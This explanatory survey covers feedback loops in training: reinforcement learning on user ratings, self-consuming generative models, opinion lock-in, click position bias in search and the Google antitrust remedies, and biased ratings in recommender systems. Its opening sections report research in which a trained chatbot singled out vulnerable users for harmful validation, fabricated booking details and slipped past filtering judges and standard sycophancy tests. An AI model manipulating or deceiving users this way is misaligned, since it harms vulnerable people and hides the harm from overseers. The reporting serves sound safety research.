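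In one pair of conversations, a restaurant owner named Mateo describes shouting at his staff and his wife. The two versions differ only in his character traits. When Mateo was open to feedback, the model encouraged him to explore the causes of his anger. When he thought the chatbot was infallible, the model told him that his staff were incompetent and that he should assert his dominance.

Simple arithmetic shows why training favours this. Suppose validating a harmful urge earns +1 from 2% of users and −1 from everyone else, while a careful answer earns 0 from everyone.

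| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone careful answers | 0 |
| Validates everyone | 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 |
| Validates only the 2% | +0.02 |

Validating every user is a very poor strategy, but validating only the vulnerable users works better than being careful with everyone. If vulnerable users are a share p of all users, the gain is p, which is positive however small the group is.

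The formula for ideal RLHF leads to the same conclusion. It reweights the answers to each prompt separately, and the user's profile is part of the prompt. With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of an answer by about 22,000. A model that began by validating a vulnerable user once in a thousand times would end up doing so about 96% of the time, regardless of the share of users who are vulnerable. In the earlier two-group example, the majority could outvote the minority because both groups were judging answers to the same prompt. Here the majority's ratings apply to different prompts, so they don't protect the minority.

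A company that looked only at average ratings would see a small improvement, from 0 to 0.02. Someone reading 100 random conversations would expect to find only two harmful ones, even if the model harmed every vulnerable user.

The argument does require the model to tell users apart accurately. If it validates a share h of vulnerable users and, by mistake, a share f of the others, then

gain = p × h − (1 − p) × f

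In a follow-up test, the two kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart from their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Half the users in that test were gameable, so on the ratings above the gain would be 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.275. With 2% gameable users, the same rates would produce a loss of about 0.18. If the 75% rate stayed the same, the model would need to behave harmfully in fewer than about 1.5% of conversations with other users to make a net gain. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the rates to depend on how common gameable users are. Targeting a minority of any size can produce a gain, but if the minority is very small, the model needs a reliable way to identify its members.

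The trait that distinguishes gameable users need not have any obvious connection with vulnerability. In another follow-up, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and learned faster than when the profiles described people as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful.

The researchers' summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, argues that the number of examples from vulnerable users probably matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris. For a product with 100 million users, even 0.1% is 100,000 people.

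Paid raters are a safer source of feedback in this respect. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. A chatbot with a memory has a great deal of information about the user who rates it. That information also makes useful personalisation possible, so a company can't remove the risk by training its model to treat everyone alike without giving up that benefit.

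### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round, using public preference data from Anthropic and a similar dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. This did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training examples.

They also had GPT-4o-mini act as a judge and remove conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a written list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they kept the conversations the judge rejected and used them as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked well everywhere.

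Using a judge to remove harmful conversations failed for two reasons. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harm, even though it had been told in the booking setting that users couldn't see the tool's errors. In therapy and politics, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model became harmful anyway. The researchers suspect that the model extrapolated. If slightly worse answers consistently earn higher ratings than slightly better ones, training can push a model further in that direction than any example it has seen. A developer would then have to check the differences between acceptable answers as well as remove the unacceptable ones.

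Filtering also changed the kind of harm. In one booking conversation, a user wanted a film festival pass but was worried about reading subtitles. The model trained without a filter made up ticket details after the tool failed, while the one trained with a filter agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The user would eventually discover that a ticket was fake, but might never realise that the chatbot had talked them out of going. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll compares this to "whack a mole", because the ratings still reward manipulation after a filter removes one form of it.

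Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. One measures sycophancy by how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user suggests or rejects an answer. The untrained model scored 0.14, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13. Training with only gameable users raised the score to 0.21. Adding Anthropic's safety data then lowered it to 0.06, better than before training. A company relying on this test would have concluded that the safety data had worked, even though the model still encouraged users' harmful urges.

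The test questions contained no hint that the user was vulnerable, so they did not prompt the model to behave as it did with vulnerable users. A reader of the researchers' summary suggested including users' profiles in the tests. The researchers expected this to reveal much more sycophancy, but not all of the harm, because their AI judges had missed some of it even when given the full conversation. A developer could also compare answers to the same message from users with different profiles, as in the Mateo example. This would work best if the developer already suspected which traits mattered.

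### How realistic the feedback is

Real people may not behave like these simulated users, and Williams and colleagues agree that some of the settings are artificial. The booking tool always failed, and trying something risky always led to a good experience. They reply that their conclusion doesn't depend on typical users, because a model could learn through training to pick out even a small minority who reward harmful answers. They expect such a minority to exist because people like validation, often rate an answer before its consequences appear, and can't see everything a chatbot does. A few may also encourage bad behaviour deliberately.

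This reply makes it plausible that gameable users exist, but the simulation made them unusually easy to learn from. The simulated users rewarded validation consistently and rated every conversation, whereas only about 0.1% of messages in Meta's experiment received a heart. Real vulnerable users might rate rarely, change their minds or use the chatbot mostly for other things. In three of the settings, the trained model and the simulated user also started as the same Llama model, so some of the high ratings may reflect a quirk of that model rather than a human weakness.

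The experiment is therefore good evidence of how this kind of feedback affects training, but poor evidence of how often companies receive it. Today's models are far more capable than Llama-3-8B, so they are probably better at recognising vulnerable people, but their developers also have better safety training and monitoring.

### Retraining on the outputs people select

The simulated users' preferences stayed the same from one round to the next, and the researchers ran the whole loop themselves. A slower loop can arise without anyone planning it, because people publish the AI outputs they like and developers collect some of that material to train the next model.

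*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this loop mathematically. Its main example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. The analysis assumes people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, extended from two outputs to any number K.

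The next model learns to reproduce the outputs people picked. When K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r), where r is the output's score, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After t rounds, the result is the same as that of ideal RLHF with β = 1/t, although nobody has trained a reward model or intended to optimise anything. Ten rounds, for example, are equivalent to a β of 0.1.

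The loop is a little slower with only four outputs to choose from, because an output's probability can at most quadruple each round. Suppose a model gives answers X and Y equally often, and people prefer X 62% of the time. The table shows the share of X when each new model learns either from the selected answers alone or from a half-and-half blend of those answers and the original even mix.

| Round | Selected answers only | Half selected, half original |
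|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 59% | 55% |
| 5 | 87% | 58% |
| 10 | 98% | 59% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove the general versions of both results. If the model learns only from selected outputs, the average of exp(r) rises until the model produces only the highest-scoring outputs that the first model could produce. If every round also includes original data, the reward still ends higher than it started, but the model stays within a limited distance of the original.

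The proofs assume that everyone shares one fixed set of preferences and that each model reproduces its training data perfectly. The experiments used artificial data and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and did not test language models. There must also be enough original data. In similar image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when someone had deliberately selected bad outputs.

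### When people's views change too

Human preferences can also change in response to a model. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which a model learns people's beliefs, repeats them to other people and then learns from those people. They argue that this could entrench a false belief, because everyone treats the model as an independent source when it is partly repeating what they told it.

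In their mathematical version, many users try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user receives a stream of noisy but unbiased measurements. The model has no measurements of its own and only combines the users' beliefs, which it then reports back to them. Let a be the weight the model gives to each user's stated confidence, and b the weight each user gives to the model's. The group locks in a false belief when

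number of users × a × b > 1

Each trip from the users to the model and back multiplies the confidence users have gained from one another by the quantity on the left. If that quantity is above 1, this confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add to it only at a steady rate. Errors in the early measurements therefore outweigh all later measurements. If the quantity is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 users, weights of 0.1 in both directions put the group exactly at the threshold.

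The formula may overstate the risk of lock-in for a popular chatbot. It implies that a million users would need weights of only 0.001 to lock in, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. The formula also leaves out two influences that could prevent lock-in. Real models learn from sources other than their users, and people check facts elsewhere.

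They also simulated the process with 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising the agents' views. On all four topics, opinions converged at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the agents began divided, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9.

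Borrowed confidence may not be the only reason for this. The agents and the authority were all copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, so they may have drifted towards opinions that the model already favoured. The agents also received no new evidence that could have changed their opinions.

### Evidence from deployed models

Parts of these loops have appeared in real products. GPT-4o became more sycophantic after OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or judgment, which supports the assumption that some users rate harmful answers highly. But neither case shows a model learning to single out those users, as the simulated model did.

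Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take highly harmful actions occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. That training may have contributed, but these platforms mostly offer companionship, so they may attract more vulnerable people, and their models may have had weaker safety training to begin with. Comparing versions of the same chatbot trained with and without user feedback would help separate these explanations.

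Qiu and colleagues studied the slower loop by looking for signs of lock-in among real users in WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT's models for about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' own messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They reasoned that if a new version of a model had learned from people whom earlier versions influenced, variety should start to fall faster when the website switched to it.

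On their main measure, the trend in variety did turn downwards at all three version changes they could study. But over the whole period, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

A new version can change what people ask for without changing what they believe. If it writes better essays, for example, more people may bring it similar school assignments. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. The WildChat data therefore show only that what people typed changed at about the time of the updates. The claim that false beliefs become locked in rests on the mathematics and the simulation. Qiu and colleagues propose testing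 the link directly with randomised trials, run either by AI companies on their own chatbots or by outside researchers using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

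## Web search: clicks and paid quality raters

A search engine chooses the order in which people see web pages, then learns from their clicks. Search engineers have used randomised trials for years to find out how a system's choices affect the feedback it receives. Search companies have also long combined clicks with scores from paid raters, who follow a written guideline to judge how relevant a page is to a query.

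Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) explain in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* why raters alone are not enough. Expert judgments are expensive, and outsiders can't judge searches of someone's private files. Raters usually see only the most promising pages for a query, and developers then treat all the others as irrelevant. Raters also have to guess what people meant. For the query "jaguar", they can only estimate how many people want the animal and how many want the car. Users know what they meant, but their clicks also depend on where the engine placed each result.

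### Position bias

In *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues recorded the eye movements of people searching the web. For some searches, they swapped results or reversed their order. People's clicks still favoured the top positions, so they were not choosing on merit alone. They may never have looked at the lower results, or they may have looked but trusted the engine to put the best one first, a tendency called trust bias.

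The study also compared clicks with manual relevance judgments and concluded that clicks are "informative but biased". Clicks are weak evidence of how relevant a result is in absolute terms, but a reasonably accurate guide to which of two results is better. For example, someone who passes over the first result and clicks the second probably prefers the second. Joachims and co-authors (2007) found that clicks are also a reasonably accurate guide for comparing results from different searches when a person rewords a query several times.

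But these comparisons are biased too. A person who clicks the top result hasn't skipped anything, so the comparisons can only favor a lower result over a higher one. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel warn that a ranking model trained on them tends to reverse the search engine's original order.

Position bias is the tendency of higher results to attract more clicks even when they are not the most relevant. The simplest way to describe it mathematically is the examination model, in which people click a result only if they see it and find it relevant:

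P(click) = P(user sees the position) × P(user finds the result relevant)

The first probability depends only on the position, and the second only on the result and the query. A click therefore shows that the result was relevant, but a missing click is ambiguous because the user may have rejected the result or never seen it.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Suppose 1,000 people make the same search. Result A is near the top, where 900 of them see it and 180 click it. Result B is further down, where only 100 see it and 50 click it.

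| Result | Users who see it | Users who click | Clicks ÷ propensity | Estimated share who find it relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 180 | 180 ÷ 0.9 = 200 | 20% |
| B | 100 | 50 | 50 ÷ 0.1 = 500 | 50% |

A has more than three times as many clicks as B, but B is the better result because half the people who saw it clicked it, compared with a fifth of those who saw A. Dividing clicks by the propensity, here the probability that a user sees the result, is called inverse propensity weighting.

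Joachims and colleagues prove that the same division lets an engine evaluate a ranking it has never shown to anyone. They measure the cost of a ranking by adding up the positions of the relevant results, so a ranking that puts them near the top has a low cost:

cost = sum of position(y) over all relevant results y

The engine can't calculate this directly because it doesn't know every relevant result. It can calculate an estimate from the clicked results alone:

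estimated cost = sum of position(y) / propensity(y) over all clicked results y

The position is the result's place in the new ranking, while the propensity comes from its place in the old ranking, where people clicked it. Take a relevant result that 10% of users saw in the old ranking and that the new ranking would put second. In one search out of ten it gets a click and adds 2/0.1 = 20 to the estimate. In the other nine it adds nothing. The average is 2, which is exactly what the result should add to the true cost. The same is true of every relevant result, since the propensity cancels out:

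propensity × position / propensity = position

The estimate is therefore correct on average, without any need to interpret missing clicks, but only if every relevant result has some chance of being seen. A page that the engine never shows gets no clicks, and weighting can't correct for that.

People also click irrelevant results by mistake. Joachims and colleagues show that, with enough data, the best ranking still gets the best estimated score under two conditions. People who see a result must be more likely to click it if it is relevant, and the click rates for relevant and irrelevant results must each be the same at every position. Trust bias violates the second condition, because people are more willing to click a less relevant result when it is near the top. Correcting for it requires a more detailed model of how people click.

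### Measuring propensities by swapping results

A search engine can't directly observe whether someone saw a result, but it can find out how much position affects the chance of being seen by showing the same result in different positions. Suppose the engine swaps the first and fifth results in a random sample of searches. If 30% of users click a result in first place and 12% click the same result in fifth place, people are 0.4 times as likely to see the fifth position as the first. The engine needs only these ratios, because multiplying every position's propensity (its chance of being seen) by the same number doesn't change which ranking has the lowest estimated loss.

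Joachims and colleagues tried this for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 positions. The propensity at the bottom of that range was about 0.12 times that at the top, so a click there counted about eight times as much. Swapping gives some people worse results, but a search engine can limit it to a small share of searches and collect the rest of its training data as usual.

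They then trained one ranking model on 21 days of weighted clicks and another on the same clicks without weights. To compare two rankings, they merged them into a single list for each search, with a fair share of the top positions for each, and counted which ranking's results people clicked more.

| Opponent of the weighted model | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's existing ranking | 87 | 48 | 83 |
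| The model trained on unweighted clicks | 95 | 60 | 102 |

The existing ranking used hand-set weights, so it was probably easier to beat than a large commercial engine's. The comparison with the unweighted model is more informative, because both models learned from the same clicks. The weighted model won 61% of the searches that produced a winner, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

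### The cost in random error

Weighting removes a systematic error but increases random error, because it multiplies the influence of a few clicks. In the example with 1,000 searches, the estimate for A would typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points and the estimate for B by about 7. With 100 searches, B's estimate would depend on about five clicks and would typically be off by 22 points.

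Engineers often limit this error by clipping, which means raising every propensity below a chosen floor to that floor. Clipping brings back some of the bias that weighting removed. A floor of 0.2 halves the random error in B's estimate but also lowers the estimate from 50% to 25%, still above A's 20%. A floor of 0.3 lowers B's estimate to 17%, which puts A ahead.

Joachims and colleagues simulated the trade-off with a public Yahoo dataset in which raters had scored the results. With few clicks, the unweighted model did better than the weighted one unless the researchers used clipping. With more clicks, the weighted model kept improving and approached the performance of a model trained on the raters' complete judgments, while the unweighted model hardly improved. Weighting also helped when the estimated propensities were somewhat too high, but when they were too low, a few clicks got far too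 much weight.

The researchers generated the simulated clicks with the examination model, so the correction suited the simulated users by design, but real people might behave differently.

### A test on Baidu's search engine

The Chinese search engine Baidu has released the largest public dataset for such a test, with more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022. Experts also rated results for about 7,000 queries on a scale from 0 to 4. The dataset's creators compared four ways of correcting for position bias, and none did significantly better overall than training on raw clicks.

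*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) found flaws in that comparison. The creators had taken their propensities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's clicks, and almost 20% of the documents were placeholders. Random ordering scored higher than any of the trained models. Hager and colleagues cleaned the data and repeated the comparison with about 1.8 million sessions.

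They estimated position bias in four ways and found each time that people strongly favoured the top positions. The table uses the experts' ratings to compare how well models trained with and without a correction ranked the results. The score adds up the ratings of the first ten results, weighting those near the top more heavily.

| Training method | Raw clicks | Inverse propensity weighting | Best other correction |
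|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 | 7.66 |
| Comparing all results in a list | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.89 |
| LambdaRank, another list-based method | 8.23 | not tested | 8.22 |

The choice of training method mattered far more than the correction. Random order scored 6.69. BM25, a 1990s formula that matches the words in a query with those on a page, scored 9.54, higher than every model trained on clicks. Models that received the BM25 score as an input still did worse than BM25 alone.

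These models all used features that Hager and colleagues had computed beforehand. When they instead trained a language model from scratch to rank results, weighting lowered its score from 8.48 to 7.45 with the list-based method, and from 7.25 to 6.30 when the model scored each result separately. With separate scoring, one other correction raised the score to 7.46.

Every correction for position that the researchers could test made the models better at predicting clicks. The corrections had captured how position affects users, but they didn't bring the rankings closer to the experts' judgments.

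Hager and colleagues consider several reasons. The models learned only from results that Baidu had shown in its top ten, while the experts also rated pages from much further down a list of 1,000 candidates. Weighting can't help with pages that had no chance of a click. The difference in pages could also explain why BM25 did so well, since matching words is a good way to reject unrelated pages, and a model trained on Baidu's top results would rarely have seen any. Also, only 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training data.

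Users and experts may also disagree about what is relevant. An expert sees only one query, whereas a user may be on the third search of a longer task. If so, a ranking could improve for users without scoring better with experts. The same problem arose in Meta's experiment with hearts, where annotators' scores fell as users' reactions improved.

The choice of measure may explain much of the apparent conflict with the earlier live test, in which users' clicks decided which ranking was better. Hager and colleagues could not show their rankings to Baidu's users and had only the experts' ratings to judge by. They also could not swap results at random, so they relied on cases in which Baidu had shown the same result in different positions, and Baidu probably had reasons for moving it. They stress that their results apply to one dataset.

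### Newer corrections

Those reasons matter because a search engine ranks first the results that people are predicted to like. High positions and high relevance therefore tend to go together in the click records, and a model can fail to separate their effects. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) treats this separation as the central problem and traces how the two become mixed through the ranking, users' trust and other influences. Random swaps avoid the problem because they assign positions by chance.

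Position bias is not the only distortion in real clicks. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023), an entry in a competition on the Baidu data, suggests that invalid or malicious clicks and differences in how results look may have disrupted attempts to learn propensities automatically. It instead used fixed weights based on click rates, rising from 1 for the first result to 2.51 for the tenth. In the Yahoo simulation, a click on the tenth result counted ten times as much as one on the first. A developer who copied weights from one site to another could therefore make large errors.

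Users also differ in how likely they are to see a given result. Suppose half are patient and see the fifth result 80% of the time, while the impatient half see it 20% of the time. If 20% of the patient users and 60% of the impatient ones would find it relevant, the true average is 40%. Out of 100 users, 8 patient and 6 impatient ones see the result, find it relevant and click. Dividing these 14 clicks by the average propensity of 0.5 gives an estimate of 28%, which is too low because the users most likely to find the result relevant are the least likely to see it. Dividing each group's clicks by its own propensity gives the correct 40%.

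In *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed a correction for such differences. They proved that, under mild assumptions, it is correct on average and has less random error than calculating a separate propensity for every user and search. They tested it on two partly simulated datasets and one real one.

Another way to reduce random error is to use information from similar pages. *Document Similarity Enhanced IPS Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) takes the similarity between low-ranked and high-ranked documents into account when weighting clicks. On two standard benchmarks, this corrected position bias better than existing weighting methods, particularly for lists of 30 or more results. This is only modest evidence, because earlier corrections also did well in simulations but then failed to help consistently on Baidu.

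### Raters and clicks at Google

Large search companies rarely reveal how they combine raters' scores with clicks, but a U.S. antitrust case made some of Google's methods public. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used exclusive distribution agreements to maintain monopolies in general search and search text advertising (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). He decided on remedies in September 2025.

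Search Engine Roundtable, a trade publication, collected technical details from the remedies decision. Google keeps a log called Glue, which records each query along with the user's language, location and type of device. It also records what appeared on the results page, what the user clicked or hovered over, and how long the user stayed. Google trains RankEmbed, one of its ranking models, on 70 days of search logs and scores from human quality raters. PPC Land, another trade publication, describes the same mix of training data.

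Combining the two sources makes sense because each provides something the other lacks. Raters can score pages that users have never seen, which can't be done by reweighting clicks. Clicks come from people with real needs and cover far more queries than a company could pay raters to judge. But these details don't show how much each source contributes to the ranking, or whether Google corrects its clicks for position bias.

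### Do top results stay on top?

An engine that ranked pages by raw clicks would create a feedback loop. In the earlier example, people see A in 90 of every 100 searches and B in 10. If 20% of users find A relevant, it gets 18 clicks per 100 searches. B would get only 10, even if everyone who saw it found it relevant. A would stay on top however many people searched, and each round of clicks would appear to justify its rank.

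Good evidence supports the first step of this loop. In the eye-tracking study, people favoured the top positions even after the researchers had rearranged the results, and clicks on Baidu show a strong position bias. In the Yahoo simulation, extra clicks barely improved the model that didn't correct for this bias.

Real search engines do not rank by raw clicks. A model that predicts relevance from a page's content can recommend a new page because people clicked similar ones, and training on raters' scores adds judgments that don't depend on what users saw. According to the court material in Search Engine Roundtable, "most of Google's quality signal is derived from the webpage itself", which should also weaken the feedback loop between rankings and clicks.

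In the Baidu results, models that ranked results well by the experts' standards also tended to agree with Baidu's existing order. They may have learned that order from clicks it had influenced, or they may have agreed with it because it was good. None of these studies followed pages through repeated rounds of retraining, so they can't show how long a page keeps a high rank it doesn't deserve.

### Why the court cared about scale

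A similar loop can affect competition between search engines. An engine with more users collects more queries and clicks, which help it improve its results and attract more users. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Closing Argument* (2025) quotes the 2024 ruling's finding that Google's exclusive agreements "deny rivals access to user queries, or scale, needed to effectively compete". The ruling also found that rivals without this scale had remained at a persistent disadvantage.

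Click statistics help explain why scale matters. In the Baidu sample that Hager and colleagues used for training, 1.78 million sessions contained 1.38 million different queries, and fewer than half of all sessions included a click. A larger sample would contain more repeated queries, but many queries would still be rare. For a given query, an engine with a tenth of a rival's traffic has about three times the random error. The error is largest for low-ranked results, because they get few clicks and those clicks need the largest weights.

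Collecting more clicks does not reduce position bias. Clicks from Google's users reflect the order in which Google showed the results, so a competitor that trained on those clicks without correcting for position would partly learn to copy Google's ranking. To make that correction, it would also need to know which results people saw and in what order.

The court refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system, but largely sided with the government on data sharing, Courthouse News reported. Google must give "Qualified Competitors" some of its user-interaction data and some data from its search index, the database of pages it can return, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief, in Google Search Antitrust*.

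Both sides have appealed. The government wants stricter remedies, including an end to Google sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the monopoly ruling overturned and argues that it competed on the merits (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). They jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are also still arguing before the trial court about how to carry out the remedies, where Google objects that the government's proposed measures go beyond what the court ordered (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

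## Recommender systems: self-selected ratings and feedback loops

A recommender system chooses songs, videos or posts for people who haven't typed a query, so it has less information than a search engine and depends heavily on how people reacted in the past. Much of the early research tried to predict the star ratings users would give to items they hadn't rated. It assumed that ratings were missing at random, meaning that people's opinions of a song didn't affect whether they had rated it.

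### Songs people chose and songs picked at random

Users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, could rate the song that was playing from one to five stars, and the service used these ratings to choose their music. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first published in 2007) tested the assumption on LaunchCast users in the US in August and September 2006. Each participant rated ten songs, which were drawn at random from a set of 1,000 and presented with 30-second clips. The researchers compared these ratings with those the same people had given to songs from the set while listening normally, focusing on 5,400 participants who already had at least ten such ratings.

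Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. The survey setting probably didn't cause this, since in about 1,700 cases someone had rated the same song both in the study and in normal use, and the two ratings agreed well.

Marlin and colleagues used data from 400 participants to estimate how likely LaunchCast was to have a rating on record, depending on what the rating would be. The table applies their estimates to an invented mix of 10,000 opinions.

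| Rating the user would give | Chance that it is on record | Opinions | Recorded ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% | 5,000 | 70 |
| 2 stars | 1.1% | 2,000 | 22 |
| 3 stars | 2.7% | 2,000 | 54 |
| 4 stars | 6.3% | 700 | 44 |
| 5 stars | 22.5% | 300 | 68 |

In this example, users would give four or five stars to 10% of the songs, but 43% of the recorded ratings are that high. The average rises from 1.9 stars to 3.1.

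Participants also said how often they rated the songs they heard. For songs they loved, 94% said "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. If these answers are accurate, users' choices about which songs to rate mainly kept neutral opinions out of the data. Those choices can't explain why a five-star opinion was 16 times as likely to be recorded as a one-star opinion. A likely reason is that LaunchCast used people's ratings to choose songs for them, so it seldom played songs they hated.

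Exposure bias arises because a system gets no reaction to an item it never shows. A missing rating can therefore mean that the user heard the song and didn't rate it, or never heard it. A missing click on a search result is ambiguous in the same way, but even a result at the bottom of the page has some chance of being seen. Most of a large music or video catalogue never appears on a given user's screen.

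Marlin and colleagues caution that the gap between the two sets of ratings doesn't by itself prove that ratings are missing not at random. For example, if LaunchCast chose songs based only on ratings it already had, a good enough model of those ratings could in principle account for the gap. The survey is stronger evidence that people's unrecorded opinions matter, since 65% of participants said their preferences affected whether they rated a song.

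The pattern of ratings will differ between products. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011) point out in *Recommender Systems* that LaunchCast users could influence the music only by rating songs, which gave them a reason to rate songs they disliked. On YouTube, about 90% of ratings at the time were five stars.

### Why ordinary tests miss the error

Suppose people rate only the songs they would give five stars. A model trained on these ratings will predict five stars for everything. Developers usually test such a model on ratings held back from training, and here it would get every one right. But if people would give all the other songs one star, the model is wrong by four stars on every song it might recommend. Marlin and colleagues use this example to show that the same bias can distort both the training and the test.

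Their experiment avoided the problem by testing on the random songs. They trained a model that sorts users into groups with similar tastes, using about 218,000 ratings from normal listening. Its predictions for the random songs were off by 1.21 stars on average. Adding estimates of how likely a rating was to be on record reduced the error to 0.71 stars. Letting the uncorrected model use more groups improved its fit to the training ratings but made its predictions for the random songs slightly worse.

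Marlin and Zemel (2009) ran both kinds of test in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*. On songs that users had chosen to rate, the uncorrected model predicted ratings significantly better than the corrected ones. On random songs, the corrected models were better at both predicting ratings and ranking songs. A company that tested only on recorded ratings would therefore have kept the model that did worse on random songs.

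The large improvement depended on having some random ratings. In another run of the 2007 experiment, the model adjusted the chances itself, starting from the good estimates. It still did better than the uncorrected model, but by much less, because it tended to treat almost every missing rating as two stars. Many combinations of tastes and rating habits can produce the same recorded ratings, so those ratings alone are a poor basis for estimating the missing ones.

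### What weighting gained

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applies inverse propensity weighting to ratings, as search engines do to clicks. It compares a recommendation to a medical treatment. A doctor who sees only the patients who chose a drug can't tell how well it would work for everyone else, and a film service that has ratings only from people who chose a film can't tell how everyone else would rate it.

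They illustrate the danger with a group of horror fans who hate romances and a group of romance fans who hate horror films. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the error arises. Suppose that if people rated every film, they would give 1,000 five-star ratings to films they love and 1,000 one-star ratings to films they hate. In practice they rate a tenth of the films they love and a hundredth of those they hate, so the service records 100 five-star ratings and 10 one-star ratings. Model A predicts four stars for the films people love and one star for those they hate. Model B predicts five stars for everything.

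| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on recorded ratings | 0.91 stars | 0.36 stars |
| Average error after weighting | 0.5 stars | 2 stars |
| True average error | 0.5 stars | 2 stars |

Model B looks better on the recorded ratings even though it would recommend horror films to people who hate them. Weighting corrects this by counting each high rating 10 times and each low rating 100 times.

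On the Yahoo data, Schnabel and colleagues trained a standard recommendation model on more than 300,000 self-selected ratings, with and without weights, and tested both versions on random songs. Weighting lowered the average error from 1.15 stars to 0.81 and the average squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. To estimate the propensities, they set aside only about 2,700 of the random ratings, or 5%.

They also built a simulated online shop with 300 coats, where 290 paid participants looked for the coat they most wanted to buy. Each participant then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. This time they estimated the propensities without a random sample, using information such as the shopper's age, the coat's colour and whether the shop had promoted the coat. Weighting reduced the squared error by only 9%, from 1.202 to 1.093. The gain may have been smaller because the propensities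 were cruder, or because the coat ratings were less biased to begin with.

Both results are more encouraging than the later tests on Baidu's search data, where weighting didn't consistently help. One difference is that Schnabel and colleagues tested their models on the same people's opinions of randomly chosen items, while the Baidu tests compared rankings with experts' judgments.

### Training on choices the recommender influenced

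LaunchCast's ratings came partly from songs that LaunchCast had chosen. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated what happens when a recommender keeps retraining on such data. Their communities have 100 users with fixed tastes, and ten new items arrive in every round. After a short start-up period in which users see only the newest items, each round works as follows:

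1. The recommender ranks the existing items for each user, and the simulation mixes new items into the list.
2. Each user picks one item that he or she hasn't had before.
3. The recommender adds these picks to its data, without allowing for the fact that its own ranking influenced them.
4. It retrains on all the data so far.

Users pick the item with the greatest appeal, where

appeal = expected enjoyment × position^(−0.8)

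The position factor is 1 for the top item and about 0.16 for the tenth. Suppose a user's expected enjoyment, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9 for a jazz album and 0.3 for a pop album. If the pop album is at the top and the jazz album is tenth, multiplying by the position factor gives appeals of 0.3 for pop and 0.14 for jazz, so the user picks pop. The recommender treats this as evidence that the user likes pop and ranks similar albums higher in the next round. It also recommends them to other users with similar histories, whose picks then seem to confirm the pattern.

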